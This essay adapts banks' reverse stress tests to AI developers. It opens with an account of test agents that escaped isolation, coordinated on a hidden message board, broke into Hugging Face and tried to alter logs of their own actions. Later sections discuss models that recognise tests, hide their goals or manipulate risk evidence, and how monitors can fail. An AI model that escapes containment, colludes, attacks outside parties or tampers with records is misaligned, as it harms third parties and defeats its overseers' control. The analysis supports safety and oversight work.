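In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

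OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report show that several protections failed or were missing at the same time:

| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got out by exploiting unknown flaws in a shared internal service |
| Isolation from other agents | Agents used the same service to exchange messages |
| Safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products | OpenAI did not apply them to these tests |
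| Monitoring of visible reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on these tests |
| Staff response to early warnings | Staff saw warning signs in May and June but let testing continue |

Two shared conditions explain most of this table. Both kinds of isolation depended on one service, which supplied the agents with software, and many separate test runs used the same credential for that service. OpenAI repaired the service in early July and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. The repair closed particular gaps but left both kinds of isolation dependent on the service.

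The other shared condition was that this was an internal test. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left out safeguards that might have limited them. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but it made the isolation far more important just when the agents had most reason to look for a way out.

OpenAI later found that its product settings could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. It also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation. METR did not check OpenAI's account, and METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so the evidence about earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

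Backward reasoning might have prevented the intrusion. Someone who started from "our test agents have broken into another company" would have asked which safeguards were running during tests, and could have answered without predicting any particular software flaw. This is easy to say in hindsight, however, and a correct answer might not have been enough. Like Silicon Valley Bank, OpenAI had evidence of the danger before the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. After an alert in late June, staff traced the activity to the tests and decided that they didn't need to stop the tests, according to OpenAI's technical report.

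METR found that the agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, which is another possible common cause of failure. The agents succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. An altered record could mislead automated graders, monitors and human investigators if they all relied on it. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

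The technical report recommends overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks. OpenAI now also monitors visible reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are given tools in evaluations or in training by trial and error. Serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But if a model's visible reasoning didn't reveal what it was doing, the monitor might raise no alert, and staff would then have no reason to pause the activity. Conventional security monitoring doesn't depend on what a model writes. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

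## Could AI developers run reverse stress tests?

AI developers already do much of what a reverse stress test requires. Meta, for example, starts from catastrophes and looks for ways they could happen. But Meta can stop once its safeguards seem good enough, whereas a British bank has to continue until it finds scenarios in which it fails despite everything it can do.

### What developers already do

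Many developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, closely resembles the first half of a reverse stress test. Meta first names the outcomes it wants to prevent, which fall under cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Its experts then describe "threat scenarios" that could lead to each outcome and list the abilities a model would need to contribute substantially. Finally, testers check whether the model has those abilities.

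Meta includes an outcome only if it is catastrophic, experts can simulate a route to it, it would be impossible at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI, and the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions keep the work manageable, but they leave out harm that builds up slowly, which Meta handles through other processes. The FSA, by contrast, told firms to include slow declines.

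For loss of control, Meta uses two failures that come before the final harms: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Many routes to catastrophe include one or both. Meta doesn't try to list the final harms because it thinks many of them can't be foreseen. The PRA's definition of bank failure likewise uses an earlier event, the loss of the market's confidence.

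Meta rates each model's risk before and after adding safeguards. It may release a high-risk model only if the safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". In July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1 on this basis. The model had reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Under the previous framework, Meta was not to release high-risk models. The revision relaxed that rule, but it also made the high rating easier to reach, because a model now generally has to contribute substantially to a threat scenario, whereas before it had to be essential to it.

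A reverse stress test would go beyond the second rating. One of Meta's example criteria is that a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks. A model that meets this standard can still give some unsafe answers. In a reverse stress test, Meta would ask what else would have to go wrong for those answers to lead to a catastrophe.

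Most other frameworks are organised around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers choose thresholds with some harm in mind, but the tests measure what the model can do and don't directly examine that harm.

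Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses thresholds, one of which is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

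Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks, and a company may do more or less in practice than it has written down. The missing risk limits matter for reverse stress testing because a bank decides whether to act by comparing its risk of failure with its risk appetite, and a developer that has set no limit can't make that comparison.

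### What the law requires

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. They must also write scenarios for each serious risk they identify, and Measure 3.3 requires them to build on those scenarios to model the risk.

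California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers use inside the company as well as public release. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

Neither regime explicitly requires a developer to test its safeguards until they fail. A reverse stress test would be one way to do the modelling the Code calls for, but a developer could also run every scenario forwards and report that its safeguards held. California's fine might discourage precise commitments, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

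### A procedure borrowed from the banks

Adapted for an AI developer, the British rules would give a procedure like this:

1. Define the failure as a specific amount of harm.
2. Assume that all existing safeguards do what they can, and count the harm that still occurs.
3. Find several scenarios that reach the failure point by different routes.
4. Rank them, with at least a rough estimate of how likely the top ones are.
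5. Take a decision whose terms the company set before the test.
6. Have the board approve the test and the decision.
7. Show the full test to outside reviewers, and repeat it every year or after a major change.

Suppose a developer is about to launch an assistant that tells a pharmacy chain's customers how to take their medicines. Pharmacists check its answers, and the developer fixes faults when someone reports them. The managers define failure as a single fault that puts 20 people in hospital. (A test for catastrophes would use a higher figure. SB 53, for instance, is concerned with incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.)

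The managers estimate the harm by multiplying four numbers: the wrong doses the assistant recommends each day, the share that pharmacists miss, the share of affected patients who need hospital treatment, and the days it takes to fix the fault. They assume that 1 in 50 patients who take a wrong dose will need hospital treatment:

| Scenario | Wrong doses a day | Pharmacists miss | Days to fix | People in hospital |
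|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| Fault while pharmacies are short of staff | 100 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| The same, over a holiday when the developer is also short of staff | 100 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| A tablet's strength changes but the drug database doesn't | 150 | 100% | 10 | 30 |
| Pharmacists gradually stop checking answers | 100 | 100% | 10 | 20 |
| A seller spreads false dosing advice online | 500 | 20% | 10 | 20 |

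The first two scenarios don't count, because the safeguards keep the harm below the failure point. The database scenario is dangerous because the pharmacists check the assistant's answers against the same database the assistant uses.

The managers think the database error could happen every few years, and the holiday fault less than once a decade. They can't put a date on the gradual decline in checking, so they place it between the two. They rank the seller's scenario separately, by how cheap and easy it would be, because the seller can react to new safeguards.

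Before the test, the board agreed to delay the launch if any scenario seemed likely to occur more than once in ten years. The database error seems likely to occur more often than that, so the launch has to wait. A separate database for the pharmacists would bring their miss rate in that scenario back to 10% and cut the number of people in hospital from 30 to 3, but it wouldn't help in the other scenarios. Halving the time to fix any fault would bring the number of people in hospital below 20 in all four scenarios.

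If the developer chooses faster repairs, the managers have to look for worse scenarios. A database error over the holiday would now take 15 days to fix and put 45 people in hospital. The board then has to decide whether a database error during the holiday is likely enough to justify a longer delay.

Developers do delay launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, according to the company's record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). With the decision in step 5, outsiders would also know in advance which findings should lead to a pause.

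### Scenario writers and underwriters

The "dark speculation" that Carpenter and colleagues propose could help find scenarios and estimate their likelihood. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, sends the underwriters one story at a time. Each time, it uses their answers to update its estimate of the overall risk, then publishes the story and the new estimate.

Their precedent is the American terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary bomb attack in Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner and wind direction. No such attack had happened, so the insurers couldn't rely on past claims. But they mainly had to estimate losses, so the exercise doesn't show that underwriters can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, which is harder.

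Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. Someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing may come to think it more likely than it is. They also suggest stories with a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the catastrophe. In the pharmacy example, the turning point could be when somebody receives the new tablets and doesn't compare the box with the database.

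Carpenter and colleagues want to use dark speculation to estimate the total risk across many stories, while a reverse stress test needs only enough scenarios to guide one organisation's decision. A developer could still take stories from such an agency and work out whether its own safeguards would keep the harm below the failure point.

### What would defeat a safety case?

A developer that has written a safety case can look for failure scenarios in its own argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a similar argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Two of its eight main claims are that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that if it has, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

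A reviewer can test this argument backwards by assuming that a catastrophe has happened and asking which claims must have been false. Suppose there is a 1% chance of undetected misalignment, and the safeguards would fail to contain it 30% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.3%. But a misaligned model that recognises tests might hide its goals from evaluators and also behave well whenever the developer tests its monitoring. If the safeguards fail against such a model 90% of the time, the chance rises to 0.9%, and the 1% may be too low as well. Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The reviewer would add that a model's ability to recognise tests could weaken several claims at once, just as one faulty update could disable several safeguards.

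Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. A reverse stress test can challenge this claim more directly than the other seven, because finding one credible and serious route that the analysts left out would count strongly against it.

### Can anyone calculate the harm?

Banks have models that use unemployment or interest rates to estimate losses, but AI developers have no agreed way to estimate the deaths or damage that would follow from a model's abilities and the state of its safeguards. The pharmacy formula is simple only because the harm in that example is so limited.

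The developer can still measure parts of the formula. It could plant wrong answers in a trial to see how many the pharmacists catch, or hold a drill over a holiday to see how long a repair takes. The share of patients who need hospital treatment is harder to measure safely, but the managers can work backwards on that too. In the database scenario, 1,500 people take a wrong dose, so at least 20 of them end up in hospital if the share is at least 1 in 75. A doctor may be able to judge whether the share could be that high without knowing the exact figure.

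Banks have a similar difficulty whenever failure depends on confidence, and the PRA lets them use their judgement.

Developers also lack a reference distribution, and they have a much shorter history than banks. The FSA dealt with this by letting firms rank scenarios, and developers could do the same using broad bands such as "every few years" or "less than once a century". They could also check their forecasters' accuracy on small faults. If the forecasters expect ten ordinary faults a year and the pharmacies report 40, the board has good reason to distrust their estimates for rare faults.

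### Scenarios that nobody lists

Meta acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. Banks can't either, so the FSA asked for several varied scenarios rather than a complete list.

A developer can get a rough idea of how much is missing by having two teams search separately. If the first team finds *a* scenarios, the second finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

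*a* × *b* / *c*

If one team lists 12 scenarios, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16, so about four are missing. If only 2 appear on both lists, the teams have found 20 scenarios, but the estimated total rises to 60. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. If both teams overlook the same unusual scenarios, the estimate will be too low, so at least one team should come from outside the company.

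Anthropic has made a related comparison between an automated system it built to find weaknesses in its safeguards and the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders' collective ability. This is useful evidence about how strong the automated search is, but both searches could still miss the same weakness.

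### Harm that depends on other people

Harm from AI often depends on people the developer doesn't control. In the pharmacy example, the chain decides how many pharmacists to employ, and the developer may not hear about cuts until customers are ill. Banks have the same problem, which is why the PRA suggests that they consider the failure of a major counterparty. A developer can likewise assume that a customer or supplier fails and ask whether its own safeguards would be enough.

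Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful companies to set the pace, which could make the world less safe. This may be a reason not to pause, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. A developer could also claim that a rival's model would have caused the same harm anyway. Meta's condition that an outcome must be impossible without general-purpose AI partly rules out this excuse, because the comparison is with a world without such models. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk relative to one another, their standards could all fall.

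A supervisor could compare several developers' tests and look for shared weaknesses, such as dependence on one supplier of monitoring software. The FSA planned to compare banks' tests in the same way.

### Keeping dangerous details private

A detailed scenario could help someone carry it out. Meta therefore publishes short descriptions of its threat scenarios but withholds the full steps and the abilities they require. In Carpenter and colleagues' procedure, the agency publishes each story, which would be unwise for some kinds of attack. Underwriters mostly need to know how large an event is and whom it affects. They can estimate much of the cost without knowing how the attackers got past the safeguards, though they need more detail to judge the probability.

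Publishing can be risky for banks too, because depositors who read how a bank is most likely to fail might withdraw their money. The ECB saw all 110 banks' scenarios in 2026 but published only combined results. A developer could similarly give reviewers the full test and publish only the failure point, the number and general type of scenarios, and the decisions that followed.

### An interest in finding nothing

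A developer that wants to launch a product has a reason not to look hard for problems. Banks had the same reason before 2008, according to the banker in Haldane's story. A reverse stress test makes it harder to report that everything is fine, because the test is incomplete until the developer finds a scenario that causes a failure. The developer could still meet the requirement with absurd scenarios, such as every pharmacist in the country falling ill on the same day, so reviewers would have to ask whether it had overlooked more likely ones.

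A developer can also rule out a scenario by changing an assumption. If the managers assume that pharmacists miss 15% of the seller's false doses instead of 20%, the number of people in hospital falls from 20 to 15 and the scenario no longer counts. Silicon Valley Bank twice changed its assumptions after unwelcome results. Reviewers should therefore also see the rejected scenarios and any assumptions that changed during the test.

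### Who could check the work?

Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. OpenAI also announced embedded evaluators in November.

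With this kind of access, evaluators could review a reverse stress test properly. They could write their own list of scenarios before seeing the company's, read the scenarios that were rejected, and ask engineers which safeguards were running. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing advanced models and should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

The public may still learn little about the evidence. In November 2026, METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. This is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

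Who chooses the reviewers also matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, concluded that the risk reports made Anthropic more transparent but still relied largely on what the company said about itself.

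AI models could help check a test, but they shouldn't be the only reviewers. Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a review of its misalignment assessment by the company's own Claude models. Such a review may catch mistakes cheaply, but a misaligned model would have a reason to hide the most important ones. Anthropic warns in its policy that highly capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment. Human reviewers would therefore need some records that the models under review couldn't have altered.

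Unlike these evaluators, bank supervisors can compel a bank to act. Anthropic (2026) has proposed laws that would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. A legislature could add a reverse stress test to those duties and let a regulator order a new test when a developer's scenarios are too mild or its decision doesn't follow from the results.
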